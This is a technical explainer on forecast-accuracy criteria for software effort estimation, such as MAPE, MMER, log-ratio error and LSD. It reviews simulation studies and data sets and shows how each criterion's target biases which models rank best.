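The simulation used 1,000 samples of 30 projects each. It compared the true model with four rivals, one pair at a time, and counted the samples in which each model scored better. Two of the rivals forecast too low.

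MAPE tended to rank models that predicted too low ahead of the true model. Myrtveit and colleagues summarise this as a tendency to select a bad model over a good one if the bad model has a smaller slope or intercept. MMER had the opposite bias, and ranked a model that predicted slightly too high ahead of the true model in 740 of the 1,000 samples.

*A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (2002), an earlier version of the paper issued as a working paper by the Norwegian business school BI, states that MAPE does not select the best model and that 15 to 25 years of results "may have misled the entire software engineering discipline". The journal version says that MAPE does not *always* select the best model and that the findings cast some doubt on earlier comparisons. The milder wording is more accurate because, even under MAPE, a model that forecasts far too high would lose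 to the true model.

### Where each criterion puts the intercept

The lognormal targets explain these results. With s = 0.6, median effort is 0.18 below mean effort on the log scale, which puts the median's intercept at 3.03 − 0.18 = 2.85. MAPE's target is another 0.36 lower, at 2.49. One of the low rivals had an intercept of 2.50, so it was almost exactly the model that minimises MAPE.

The table compares the true model with a model that has the same slope and an intercept of 2.50. The scores are expected values calculated from the lognormal distribution, not averages from the simulation. Absolute error is expressed as a share of mean effort, and all scores are for projects of a single size.

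| Criterion | Best intercept | True model (3.03) | Low model (2.50) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 2.49 | 0.67 | 0.45 | Low model |
| Absolute error | 2.85 | 0.47 | 0.50 | True model |
| Balanced relative error | 2.85 | 0.79 | 0.93 | True model |
| Squared log error | 2.85 | 0.39 | 0.48 | True model |
| RMSE, as a share of mean effort | 3.03 | 0.66 | 0.78 | True model |
| MMER | 3.21 | 0.47 | 0.86 | True model |

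The gap on MAPE is so wide that the low model should rank first in nearly every sample of 30 projects. Even a model that forecast only a quarter of mean effort would have an expected MAPE of 0.65, slightly better than the true model's 0.67.

The intercept that minimizes expected MMER is 0.18 above the true one. Any model with the true slope and an intercept up to about 0.38 too high has a lower expected MMER than the true model, which is why MMER selected the slightly high rival in 740 samples.

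The true model beats the low one on the three criteria with a best intercept of 2.85 only because its intercept is closer to that value. It is 0.18 above 2.85, while the low model's is 0.35 below. A rival with an intercept of 2.85 would have a better expected score than the true model on all three criteria. On balanced relative error and squared log error, so would any rival with an intercept between 2.67 and 3.03. Whether a criterion passes a test like this therefore depends partly on which rivals the researcher includes.

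### LSD and the relative standard deviation

RMSE targets the mean, but a few large projects dominate it when errors are multiplicative. Two other criteria from this line of research also target the mean but give large projects less influence.

The first is the logarithmic standard deviation, LSD. Let e be the log of actual effort minus the log of forecast effort, which is −u, and let s² be the estimated variance of e. Then, for n projects:

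LSD = √( Σ (e + s²/2)² / (n − 1) )

If a model forecasts mean effort correctly and errors are lognormal, e averages −s²/2, because the median is below the mean. Adding s²/2 makes the average zero. If a model's intercept is off by d, the expected value of LSD² is approximately s² + d², which is smallest at d = 0. In the simulation's setting, the true model has an LSD of about 0.60 and the low model about 0.80.

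With 30 projects per sample, the low model would beat the true one in about 22% of samples on plain squared log error. The shift in LSD would reduce that to about 1%.

LSD has a built-in advantage because its s²/2 correction is right only for lognormal errors, which the researchers simulated. Myrtveit and colleagues accept that LSD may be inappropriate for additive models. LSD also uses a single s² for all projects. If small projects varied more than large ones in percentage terms, the correction would be too small for the small projects and too large for the large ones.

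The second criterion is the relative standard deviation, RSD. It divides each error by the project's size in function points, x:

RSD = √( Σ ((actual − forecast) / x)² / (n − 1) )

Myrtveit and colleagues derive RSD from the model y = α + βx + xε, in which y is effort, x is size in function points, and ε has constant variance. Dividing by x gives y/x = α/x + β + ε, whose error no longer grows with size. RSD estimates the standard deviation of ε. Effort per function point is a common measure of productivity, so RSD is the typical error in forecasting a project's productivity.

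RSD looks much like a percentage error, but its denominator is known before the project starts, so the target remains the mean. However, RSD suits only models with one size variable, and it assumes that effort is roughly proportional to size, which is reasonable for exponents such as 0.943 and 1.05.

### Low forecasts also look less variable

In 2001, Kitchenham and colleagues had analyzed MAPE using the ratio of estimate to actual, z = e^u. A perfect forecast has z = 1, and MAPE is the average distance of z from 1. They therefore argued that MAPE measures the spread of z and should not be called a measure of accuracy.

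This helps explain why the low models succeeded. Multiplying every forecast by a constant multiplies the standard deviation of z by the same constant. When Foss and colleagues cut the Finnish forecasts by 63%, they also cut the spread of z by 63%, although the change added no information about which projects would take longer.

However, MAPE measures spread alone only if z is centred on 1. A model whose forecasts are always double the actual effort has no spread but a MAPE of 1. Kitchenham and colleagues recognise this problem and point out that an analyst can correct a systematic bias. A model with a poor score may therefore be the better one after a simple adjustment.

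They relate pred(25) to kurtosis, a measure of how peaked a distribution is, because a peaked distribution has more values close to its centre. This interpretation works only for models with the same centre and spread. In a worked example, they assume that z is normally distributed around 1 and convert a MAPE of 0.5 into a pred(25) of 46. The mean distance from the centre of a normal distribution is 0.80 standard deviations, so they should have divided 0.5 by 0.80 to get the standard deviation, but they multiplied instead. The standard deviation is therefore 0.63, not 0.40, and pred(25) should be 31.

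Their main example uses 81 projects that Jean-Marc Desharnais collected for a master's thesis in Montreal in 1989. They used three models to predict effort from function points and scored them on the same projects.

| Method | MAPE | pred(25) | Mean of z | Median of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.697 | 42 | 1.463 | 1.045 |
| Median regression | 0.652 | 42 | 1.384 | 1.000 |
| Least squares on logs | 0.599 | 31 | 1.251 | 0.904 |

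The log model has the best MAPE and the worst pred(25). MAPE ranks the methods in the same order as the mean of z, which a few very high forecasts can greatly increase. The log model produces fewer extreme overestimates, but fewer of its forecasts are close to the actual value.

Significance tests on percentage errors found the log model better than both of the others at the 1% level, but the same kinds of test on absolute errors found no significant difference between the three. A small p-value shows that a difference on a given criterion is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is not a reason to choose that criterion.

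Kitchenham and colleagues recommend that researchers publish boxplots of z or of the errors in hours, which show bias and spread separately. They also object that MAPE penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, even though underestimates do more harm in most software projects.

### Regression against analogy

The 2003 simulation compared fixed formulas, whereas most published studies compare different kinds of model, each fitted to the same projects. The results of these studies conflict. Of the 20 studies of regression and estimation by analogy that Mair and Shepperd reviewed, seven favoured regression, nine favoured analogy and four favoured neither.

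Estimation by analogy averages the effort of the past projects most similar to a new one. For a new project of 1,300 function points, the closest Finnish project has 1,282 and took 22,670 hours, which is the forecast if only one neighbour is used.

Myrtveit and colleagues asked whether the usual way of comparing such models gives the same answer each time. They took the Finnish regression line as the true relationship, multiplied it by a lognormal factor with mean 1 and s = 0.79, and drew 1,000 samples of 40 projects. In each sample they left out one project at a time, fitted both models to the other 39 and forecast the missing one. For analogy, they chose the number of neighbours that scored best on the criterion in use, which gave it an advantage.

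| Criterion | Samples won by regression | Samples won by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| MMER | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| Balanced relative error | 91.9% | 8.1% |
| Absolute error | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Error divided by the larger of forecast and actual | about 69% | about 31% |

A researcher would almost always have recommended analogy under MAPE and regression under MMER. Regression usually came first on the other three criteria, but a study with one sample would have reached the opposite conclusion between 8% and 31% of the time. Choosing the number of neighbours by balanced relative error throughout produced a similar but less consistent pattern.

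The direction of the MAPE result is hard to reconcile with the set-up, though. An average of similar projects' efforts estimates the mean, while the regression forecast, converted back from logs without a correction, estimates the median, which is 27% lower here. Since MAPE favours lower forecasts, regression should have the advantage. The analogy model's ratio of forecast to actual averages about e^0.62, or 1.87, however many close neighbours it uses, so its expected MAPE cannot be much below 0.87. The regression's is about 0.8. The same reasoning suggests that analogy should usually do better on MMER.

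The published results are the opposite of what was expected on these two criteria, and as expected on the other three. Either swapped labels or a fitting step that the paper does not describe would explain the discrepancy. In either case, MAPE and MMER disagree about which model is better, so the results still show that the choice of criterion can determine which model ranks higher. The table is weaker evidence for the suggestion by Myrtveit and colleagues that MAPE in particular favours analogy, or machine learning methods more generally.

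### How many projects a comparison needs

Port and Korte (2008) examined sampling error in *Comparative studies of the model evaluation criterions mmre and pred*. A published MAPE is an estimate from a limited number of projects, and another sample would give a different figure.

With lognormal errors, the true model in the 2003 simulation has an expected MAPE of 0.67, with a standard error of 0.14 for a sample of 30 projects. Two studies of this model could easily report MAPEs of 0.55 and 0.80. A few projects that finish with unusually little effort cause much of this variation.

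Scoring two models on the same projects removes some noise, but reliably ranking models with similar expected errors still takes many projects. On absolute error, the true model's expected advantage over the low model is only 3% of mean effort. With 30 projects, the low model would come first in roughly a third of samples. Even if all projects were the same size, it would take more than 300 for the true model to come first in 95% of samples. According to Myrtveit and colleagues, typical software data sets have between 10 and 100 projects.

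More data would not help MAPE in the same way, because MAPE converges on a target that differs from the true model. As the number of projects grows, MAPE becomes more likely to rank the low model above the true one.

### Standardised accuracy, and what MAPE is still good for

In 2012 Shepperd and MacDonell proposed a replacement called standardised accuracy. It compares a model's mean absolute error with that of random guessing, in which the forecast for each project is the actual effort of another project picked at random:

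standardised accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error of the model / mean absolute error of random guessing)

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing, and a negative score is worse than guessing. Like MAPE, the score has no units, but it does not divide each error by the actual outcome.

For three projects of 50, 100 and 200 hours, random guessing has a mean absolute error of 100 hours. A model that always forecasts the median, 100 hours, has errors of 50, 0 and 100, which average 50. Its standardised accuracy is therefore 0.5, even though it doesn't distinguish between the projects. This makes a constant forecast of the median a harder baseline to beat than random guessing.

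On a given data set, the error of random guessing is the same for every model, so standardised accuracy ranks models in the same order as mean absolute error. Like mean absolute error, it favours forecasts of the median and emphasises large projects. In the 2003 simulation, a model that forecast median effort would still have a better expected score than the true model.

MAPE was still often used a decade later to evaluate both models and the estimates of software professionals. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl concluded in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)* (2022) that it is a proper criterion for estimates of the most likely effort (the mode), but not for estimates of the median.

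The forecast that minimises expected MAPE equals the most likely effort when effort is lognormal, but not for every distribution. If effort follows a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 2, which has about the same relative spread as the 2003 simulation, the most likely effort is half the mean, while that forecast is 35% of the mean.

When effort is lognormal, a manager who asks developers for the most likely number of hours can reasonably score their answers with MAPE, but adding those answers up would produce too small a budget. With s = 0.6, the most likely effort is 58% of the mean, so a firm that budgeted for many such projects this way would expect to fall 42% short of the hours it needed, even if every estimate had the best possible expected MAPE.

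## The 2015 contest between percentage, symmetric percentage and log criteria

Tofallis proposed the log ratio of forecast to actual as an alternative relative criterion to MAPE, and compared the two in simulations with multiplicative errors. The log criterion was much better for choosing between models, whereas MAPE systematically favours models that forecast too low. A hypothetical contest shows how large the difference can be, and where sMAPE and LSD, the shifted log criterion from the 2003 software study, would rank.

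### Five models and samples of 30

Suppose each sample contains 30 outcomes, each equal to a fixed level m times a lognormal error with a geometric mean of 1. The standard deviation of the log errors, s, is 0.4. Each of five models forecasts a constant. The true model forecasts m, two forecast less and two forecast more, with neighbouring forecasts about 6.5% apart.

In any sample, the level with the best score lies somewhere around the criterion's target, and the true model comes first if it is the candidate nearest to that level. The lognormal formulas put MAPE's target at 0.85m and LSD's at 1.08m, while squared log error and sMAPE both target m itself. A rough calculation then gives the share of samples in which each criterion would choose a model that is too low, the true model, or a model that is too high:

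| Criterion | Too low | True level | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared log error | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| sMAPE | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| LSD | 7% | 19% | 74% |
| MAPE | 90% | 7% | 3% |

Picking one of the five models at random would find the true one 20% of the time, so LSD does slightly worse than chance and MAPE much worse. The two criteria regularly favour models on opposite sides of the true one.

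The winning figure is only 34% because the task is hard. When log errors are normally distributed, squared log error ranks the models by their likelihood. If each of the five models were equally likely to be the true one, no other criterion could pick the right model more often on average.

With less noise, the criteria would differ much less, because the distance between their targets shrinks with s². At s = 0.1, the same candidates would give a success rate of 92% for squared log error, 91% for LSD, 84% for sMAPE and 80% for MAPE. LSD now does better than sMAPE because its target is only 0.5% too high, while sMAPE still has more sampling noise.

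Larger samples would widen the gap between the criteria. With 300 cases and s = 0.4, squared log error would find the true level in 84% of samples and sMAPE in 71%. LSD would find it in about 2%, and MAPE almost never.

### Why sMAPE does worse than squared log error

sMAPE and squared log error have the same target here, so a difference in target can't explain the gap between 26% and 34%. One possible cause is that sMAPE flattens out for large misses.

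The absolute log ratio, |u|, helps to test this explanation. It has the same target under lognormal errors and does not flatten, but for small errors it grows linearly, like sMAPE, rather than quadratically. Under each criterion, the level with the best score varies from sample to sample, and a larger variance means more wrong choices.

| Criterion | Variance of the best-scoring level, relative to squared log error | Implied success rate |
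|---|---|---|
| Squared log error | 1.00 | 34% |
| Absolute log ratio | 1.57 | 27% |
| sMAPE, s = 0.4 | 1.70 | 26% |

Most of the loss therefore comes from replacing squared log error with the absolute log ratio. Squared log error in effect averages the logs of the outcomes, while the absolute log ratio takes their median, which is a noisier estimate than the average in a normal sample. Flattening adds only about one more percentage point to the loss at this noise level. It would matter more for noisier data. At s = 0.8, the relative variance for sMAPE is 2.08, and flattening accounts for almost half of the excess over squared log error.

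The advantage of squared log error also depends on the log errors being normally distributed. If a few cases had badly wrong records, they would affect sMAPE less, because it levels off for large errors, and the ranking of the two criteria could reverse.

### Additive noise

LSD looks ill-suited to additive errors because the s²/2 term in its formula comes from the lognormal distribution. Myrtveit and colleagues had conceded this.

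The correction works more widely than its derivation suggests. Suppose the outcome is A = m(1 + δ), where δ is a relative error with mean zero and variance v. For small errors, ln(1 + δ) is approximately δ − δ²/2, so the mean of ln A is about v/2 below ln m. The variance of the log errors is close to v, so adding s²/2 cancels most of the shortfall, whatever the shape of the error distribution, as long as the relative spread is moderate.

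With symmetric additive noise, the mean and the median both equal the true curve. LSD and sMAPE then target approximately the right level, but LSD has less sampling noise. Squared log error targets a level about v/2 too low, and MAPE one about v too low. LSD should therefore do best of the four when the additive noise is moderate and normally distributed. If the spread is constant in the original units, though, an analyst has little reason to use a relative criterion, since ordinary squared error matches that kind of noise.

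### Which mean defines the true model

The main objection to a contest of this kind concerns how the true model is defined. Foss and colleagues used a random factor with an arithmetic mean of 1, so their true model was the mean of the outcomes. The random factor in the five-model contest has a geometric mean of 1. For lognormal errors, this makes the true model the median, which minimizes expected squared log error.

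The data give no basis for choosing between these conventions. The 2003 simulation would have produced the same projects with an intercept of 2.85 instead of 3.03 and a random factor with geometric mean 1. Changing the convention while keeping every simulated project would change which curve counts as true, and could change a researcher's conclusions about the criteria.

The rough calculation for s = 0.4 shows how much depends on the label:

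| Criterion | Success rate if the true level is the geometric mean | Success rate if the true level is the arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Squared log error | 34% | 19% |
| sMAPE | 26% | 19% |
| LSD | 19% | 33% |
| MAPE | 7% | 2% |

Squared log error and LSD almost swap places. The contest therefore shows only that each does well when its own target counts as the truth, not that one is better in general. The advantage that Tofallis found for the log criterion over MAPE holds under either convention in this contest, because MAPE's target lies below both means.

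In practice, the choice of criterion depends on which mean the user needs. A firm budgeting for many projects needs the arithmetic mean, because the expected total is the sum of the projects' means. Suppose it has 20 similar projects with a median of 1,000 hours each and s = 0.6. Geometric-mean forecasts add up to 20,000 hours, but the expected total is about 23,900, so the budget would be 16% too small.

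Such a firm can still use squared log error if it converts the forecasts afterwards. For lognormal errors, it does this by multiplying each forecast by e^(s²/2), which is 1.20 when s = 0.6. An analyst can estimate s² from the scatter of past log errors. With only 30 past projects, the multiplier is uncertain by about 5%.

If the errors are not lognormal, the analyst can multiply the forecast by the average ratio of actual to forecast in past projects. This method does not assume a particular shape for the errors, but it does assume that the ratio has the same average for small and large projects. This multiplier also minimises average QLIKE, the ratio criterion that targets the mean.

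Squared log error penalises a correctly converted forecast, because the conversion moves it away from the median and adds s⁴/4 to its expected score. The firm should therefore either compare its models on squared log error and then convert the winner, or convert all of them and compare them on a criterion that targets the mean.

### Proof that squared log error yields the geometric mean

For a sample of n outcomes A₁ to Aₙ and a single forecast F, let L be the average of their logarithms. The average squared log error splits into two parts:

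average of (ln F − ln Aᵢ)² = average of (ln Aᵢ − L)² + (ln F − L)²

The cross term disappears because the deviations of the logs from their average, L, sum to zero. The first part does not depend on the forecast, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when ln F = L. So the best forecast is e^L, which is the geometric mean, the nth root of A₁ · A₂ · … · Aₙ.

For projects of 50, 100 and 200 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1,000,000, which is 100. The proof does not require lognormal errors. If the errors are lognormal, the geometric mean also equals the median.

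Tofallis proves the corresponding result for regression. A model fitted by minimizing the squared log ratio predicts the geometric mean of the outcome at each value of the input, provided the model is flexible enough. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship will be too high for some inputs and too low for others. Even then, the log errors will average zero if the analyst can scale all the forecasts by a common factor.

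According to Tofallis, models fitted by minimizing MAPE do not predict any simple statistic, which limits theoretical analysis of them. Gneiting had already identified their target as a reweighted median, but a project manager would be unlikely to ask for that quantity.

### Fitting models by MAPE or by log error

An analyst can use an accuracy criterion to fit a model as well as to compare finished ones. When fitting, the analyst chooses the coefficients that give the lowest average score on past data.

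Fitting by MAPE is straightforward. *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015) shows that minimising MAPE is equivalent to minimising absolute error with each case weighted by 1 / A, where A is the actual effort. For a line a + b · FP, the percentage error equals |a / A + b · FP / A − 1|, so an analyst can divide each row by A and run an ordinary median regression without an extra intercept. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) adapts a more flexible method, kernel quantile regression, in the same way. It also mentions an electricity forecasting contest that used MAPE to measure forecast quality.

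The 2015 paper also proves that, with growing data and suitably flexible models, the expected MAPE of the fitted model can approach the lowest achievable value. This consistency result applies only to MAPE. A better algorithm or a larger data set brings the forecasts closer to the values that minimize expected MAPE, which stay below the median.

The Finnish projects from the 2003 study show the likely size of the effect. The log regression fitted to them, which minimises squared log error, has s = 0.79 and forecasts about 3,700 hours for a project of 500 function points. If the errors are lognormal, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is about 2,000 hours, 46% lower, and 79% of such projects would take longer.

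Neither figure suits a budget, which should be based on the mean. For this project the mean is about 5,100 hours, or about 37% above the geometric mean. The figures of 2,000, 3,700 and 5,100 hours all come from the same experience with past projects and differ only in the quantity being forecast.

A forecast of the geometric mean can also be too low for most projects in a data set. For Kitchenham and colleagues' log regression on the 81 Desharnais projects from Montreal, the median ratio of forecast to actual effort was 0.904. A few projects that took far less effort than forecast would explain this, because they lower the geometric mean without moving the median.

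### The 1997 proposal

Lo and Gao (1997) had proposed fitting effort models by squared log error before 2015. In *Assessing Software Cost Estimation Models*, they minimised the sum of squared logs of estimate divided by actual. They also explained how to do this with ordinary statistical software, by taking logs of both the recorded effort and the whole model formula and then running a non-linear least-squares fit. The model can still be a straight line in the original units.

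They compared three ways of fitting a power curve to the Desharnais projects. To allow for programming languages, they weighted the function points, so that a function point in a fourth-generation language counted as only 0.2. The results, with z again standing for forecast divided by actual, were:

| Fitted by minimising | MAPE | pred(25) | Standard deviation of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.33 | 49 | 0.439 |
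| Squared percentage error | 0.30 | 48 | 0.344 |
| Squared log error | 0.32 | 56 | 0.423 |

The fit that minimized squared percentage error had the best MAPE, but it under-predicted more than 70% of the projects, while the log fit under-predicted about half. The contrast was sharper with unweighted function points, where both fits had a MAPE of 0.58 but only 11% of the percentage-error fit's forecasts were within 25% of the actual effort, compared with 37% of the log fit's.

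Lo and Gao read the last column as a measure of consistency, and argued that a model with a low standard deviation of z is easier to calibrate for a new firm. But a model that forecasts low will also appear consistent by this measure, as the lowered Finnish line did. If s is 0.38, the lognormal formulas give a standard deviation of 0.42 for the log fit and 0.34 for the percentage-error fit, almost exactly the figures in the table. The two differ only because the second model forecasts about 20% lower.

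Their calibration test supports this reading. They applied the three models to 15 projects from another firm's data, and the standard deviations were 0.57, 0.42 and 0.53. After they multiplied each model's forecasts by a constant to make the average z equal to 1, the standard deviations were 0.58, 0.57 and 0.57. The second model's apparent advantage in consistency had come from its low forecasts.

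Symmetry alone does not stop a criterion from favouring high or low forecasts. Lo and Gao justified the log criterion on the grounds that it gives the same score when forecast and actual swap places, so it should not favour forecasts on either side. Squared error has the same symmetry but targets the mean, and 62% of outcomes fall below the mean when errors are lognormal with s = 0.6. The log criterion is unbiased in the sense that its log errors average zero, but an analyst who cares about total hours would still call it biased.

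Miyazaki and colleagues had proposed an earlier remedy, balanced relative error, in 1991. Lo and Gao objected that it penalises underestimates too severely. A forecast of 5% of the actual effort has a percentage error of 0.95 but a balanced relative error of 19. The log ratio is about −3 and its square about 9, so squared log error reduces the penalty but does not remove it. Lokan had also compared effort models fitted by different criteria before the 2015 simulations.

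### The log ratio as a measure of relative change

The log ratio is much older outside software research. *On Absolute and Relative Change* (2020) traces it to an 1879 paper by McAlister. Tornqvist and colleagues give the most general argument for it, proving that it is the only measure of relative change that is symmetric, additive and normed.

Symmetric here means that reversing a change changes only the sign of the measure. Additive means that the measures of two successive changes sum to the measure of the total change. Normed means that the measure agrees with the ordinary percentage change when changes are very small.

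Any relative measure depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so additivity requires a function H with H(pq) = H(p) + H(q) for all positive ratios p and q. The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm, and the third condition sets the multiple to 1. Symmetry follows from additivity, because a change and its reversal must sum to zero.

Tornqvist and colleagues illustrate additivity with Finland's exports between 1978 and 1979. Prices rose 12.3% and volume 9.9%, but the value of exports rose 23.4%, more than the sum. The log changes in price and volume, 11.6 and 9.4, add up to the log change in value, 21.0. Log forecast errors add up in the same way. If a team forecasts effort as size times hours per function point, the log error in effort is exactly the sum of the log errors in size and hours per function point, so an analyst can tell how much each part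 contributed.

The log ratio is also a percentage error. It equals F − A divided by the logarithmic mean of F and A, which lies between their geometric and arithmetic means. For a forecast of 200 and an actual value of 100, MAPE divides the error of 100 by 100, sMAPE divides it by 150, and the log ratio in effect divides it by about 144.

These results support the log ratio as a way to express a single error, but they do not determine how to combine many errors. The axioms are consistent with averaging either the squares of the log ratios, which favors forecasting the geometric mean, or their absolute values, which favors forecasting the median.

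### Electron fluxes and the median log error

Morley, Brito and Welling (2018), in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, build on Tofallis's proposal but combine the errors differently. They evaluate forecasts of electron flux in the Earth's radiation belts, where the flux can vary by several orders of magnitude along one satellite orbit. They wanted a measure that penalises over- and under-forecasting by the same factor equally, is little affected by bad data and is easy to read as a percentage.

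Their median symmetric accuracy takes the absolute log ratio of each forecast, finds the median, and converts it back:

median symmetric accuracy = 100 · (e^(median of |u|) − 1)

A score of 25% means that half of the forecasts are within a factor of 1.25 of the observation. A companion measure of bias applies the same conversion to the median of u and keeps the median's sign.

In one test, Morley and colleagues multiplied an artificial flux series by lognormal noise. The median symmetric accuracy was 22.7% and MAPE was 24.3%. The two measures of bias differed more, with the forecasts 5.0% too high by the average percentage error and 1.1% too low by the median-based measure. The noise factor had a median of 1 and s of about 0.3, which gives it an average of about 1.05, so the 5% reflects the skew of the lognormal distribution.

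They also report a MAPE of 50% for a forecast of twice the observed value and 100% for a forecast of half the observed value, but the formula gives 100% for the first and 50% for the second. In another test, they describe replacing 10% of the noise with noise eight times as wide, and report that MAPE rose only from 24.3% to 24.7%. By the lognormal formula, that much contamination should raise the expected MAPE to roughly 200% and the median symmetric accuracy to about 26%. The contamination in the published run was probably far milder than described, so the figures understate how much more robust the median measure is than MAPE.

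Robustness is a disadvantage when the large errors are real. Suppose two models have identical errors on the 60% of cases they forecast best. On the other 40%, one is wrong by a factor of 2 and the other by a factor of 100. The models have the same median symmetric accuracy, but their squared log errors differ greatly. Morley and colleagues accept that no single measure suits every purpose, and theirs suits data in which extreme errors mostly come from faulty measurements.

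They also warn against calculating MAPE on the logarithms of the fluxes, as some radiation-belt studies have done. If two forecasts are both 70% too high, one for a flux of 100 and the other for a flux of 100,000, their percentage errors on base-10 logs are 11.5% and 4.6%. Dividing by the log of the observation makes the same proportional error look smaller at high fluxes and makes the score depend on the units. The log ratio needs no such division because the difference between the logs of the forecast and the observation is already a relative error.

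## Five software data sets: does percentage error depend on project size?

In the 2003 simulation, a project's relative error had the same distribution at every size. Software researchers who use percentage criteria on real projects make a similar assumption. Myrtveit and colleagues explain that using MRE (the percentage error of a single project) implies that error is proportional to size, which means a size exponent of g = 1. A miss of 1 person-month on a project of 10 person-months then counts the same as a miss of 10 on a project of 100.

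If that is right, MRE should not rise or fall with project size. Erik Stensrud, Tron Foss, Barbara Kitchenham and Ingunn Myrtveit tested this on five sets of software projects. They first found that small projects had larger percentage errors, but then found, using the same data, that size made no difference.

### Why zero correlation is necessary but not sufficient

In *A Further Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between MRE and Project Size*, Stensrud, Foss and colleagues (2003) say that zero correlation between MRE and size is necessary but not sufficient for MAPE to be a meaningful summary.

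MAPE depends on the mix of projects unless percentage error is independent of project size. Suppose a model has an average MRE of 100% on small projects and 50% on large ones. Its MAPE is 90% on data from a firm with four small projects for every large one, and 60% on data from a second firm where the proportions are reversed. A researcher comparing the two figures might conclude that the model works better in the second firm, when the only difference is that it has more large projects.

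A lack of correlation between MRE and project size does not prove that percentage error is independent of size. A correlation coefficient measures a straight-line trend, so it can miss other patterns. If average MRE is 90% for small projects, 30% for medium ones and 90% for large ones, the correlation can be zero, but the overall average of 70% describes none of the three groups. The spread can also change with size while the average stays the same. For example, the estimates for small projects could all be off by 50%, while half of those for large projects are exact and the other half are off by 100%.

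MAPE can rank the wrong model first even if the distribution of MRE is the same at every project size, because lowering every forecast can reduce MAPE, as it did for the Finnish projects. When the distribution of relative error doesn't depend on size, lowering every forecast by the same percentage leaves MRE as unrelated to size as before. A flat plot of MRE against size therefore shows that one average can represent both small and large projects, but not that a model with a lower average is better.

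### Opposite results from the same projects

The five data sets are Albrecht, Kemerer, Finnish, DMR and Accenture-ERP. The Albrecht set has 24 projects from IBM, and the Kemerer set has 15 business projects. The Finnish projects come from different companies, but one person collected all the data. DMR is also called the Desharnais set. Accenture-ERP covers projects that installed enterprise resource planning systems, the packaged software that large firms use for accounting, purchasing and similar functions.

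The team reported its first results in two conference papers, *MRE and Heteroscedasticity* (2001) and *An Empirical Validation of the Relationship Between the Magnitude of Relative Error* (Stensrud, Foss and colleagues, 2002). Both plotted MRE against each project's actual effort and found a negative correlation, so small projects appeared to have larger percentage errors.

In the 2003 journal paper, Stensrud and colleagues plotted MRE against predicted effort instead, and the correlation disappeared. The abstract gives no coefficients or significance levels, and says only that the data "suggest" that MRE and project size are uncorrelated. It also says that the paper explains the apparent contradiction with the earlier papers.

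By 2005, two members of the team had accepted the later result. Myrtveit and colleagues write that the claim that MRE does not vary with size "seems to hold", and cite the 2003 paper as evidence. They add that the standard deviation of the errors in hours increases with size, as expected if errors are roughly proportional to size.

### Six projects sorted in two ways

A small example can reproduce both results. A model forecasts 100 hours for each project in one pair, 200 for each in a second pair and 400 for each in a third. In each pair, one project takes half the forecast hours and the other takes double.

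| Forecast | Actual | Error in hours | MRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 200 | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| 400 | 800 | 400 | 50% |

The average MRE is 75% at every forecast value, so the model is equally accurate by this measure for small and large projects. The correlation between MRE and the forecast is zero.

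If an analyst sorts the same six projects by actual effort, a trend appears:

| Actual effort | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average MRE | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% | 50% |

The correlation between MRE and the logarithm of actual effort is now −0.77. The smallest projects on this list are small partly because they took less effort than forecast, and the largest are large partly because they took more. The small projects therefore tend to be overestimates, which MRE penalizes more than underestimates, so their MRE is higher.

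The direction of the trend depends on the denominator. MMER, which divides each error by the forecast, is also 75% at every forecast, but it rises from 50% for the smallest projects to 100% for the largest when an analyst sorts them by actual effort. From the same six projects, a researcher using MMER would conclude that large projects are harder to estimate, while one using MRE would conclude that small projects are.

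The choice of size measure also matters for signed errors. *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?*, by Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham, reports that results on percentage cost overruns conflict depending on whether project size is measured by actual or estimated cost.

### The general result

The effect does not depend on the numbers in the example. Let u again be the log of forecast divided by actual, so that ln A = ln F − u. Suppose that u has the same distribution at every forecast and is symmetric around zero. This is constant relative error, with no tendency to forecast too high or too low. MRE can then be written as a product:

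MRE = |e^u − 1| = e^(u/2) · (e^(|u|/2) − e^(−|u|/2))

Taking logs gives ln MRE = u/2 + h(|u|), where h(|u|) is the log of the bracket and depends only on how large the miss is, not on its direction.

Since u is unrelated to the forecast, so is ln MRE, and a plot against forecasts is flat. Actual effort, however, contains −u. The covariance of u/2 with −u is −s²/2, where s² is the variance of u. The other term, h(|u|), contributes nothing, because it is the same for an overestimate and an underestimate of equal size. If an analyst regresses ln MRE on ln A, the expected slope is therefore:

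slope = −½ · s² / (s² + t²)

Here t² is the variance of the log forecasts, and s² / (s² + t²) is the share of the variation in log effort that the model does not explain. The slope is therefore −(1 − R²) / 2, where R² is the share the model explains. In the six-project example, R² is 0.4 and the slope is −0.3.

The artefact is therefore largest for poor models. As R² approaches 1, forecasts and actuals rank the projects in the same order, so it hardly matters which one the analyst uses. As R² approaches 0, the slope approaches −0.5. Two models applied to the same projects could show different "effects of size" just because one predicts better than the other.

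The Finnish projects give an idea of how strong the effect is in practice. Myrtveit and colleagues report that the log regression has an exponent of 1.05 with a standard error of 0.16, which implies an R² of about 0.54 for 38 projects. With lognormal errors and s = 0.79, the expected MRE is 78% at every forecast. Sorted by actual effort, it would be roughly:

| Actual effort, relative to the middle of the data set | Expected MRE |
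|---|---|
| One tenth | 247% |
| One third | 111% |
| Equal | 52% |
| 3 times | 46% |
| 10 times | 61% |

The slight rise at the end occurs because the effort for nearly all of the largest projects is underestimated, with forecasts typically about a third of the actual effort. Overall, the expected correlation between MRE and the log of actual effort is about −0.4. In a sample of 38 projects, this correlation would usually be statistically significant, even though relative error is constant by construction. The negative correlations in the two conference papers are therefore not evidence against constant relative error, because they would be expected if it held.

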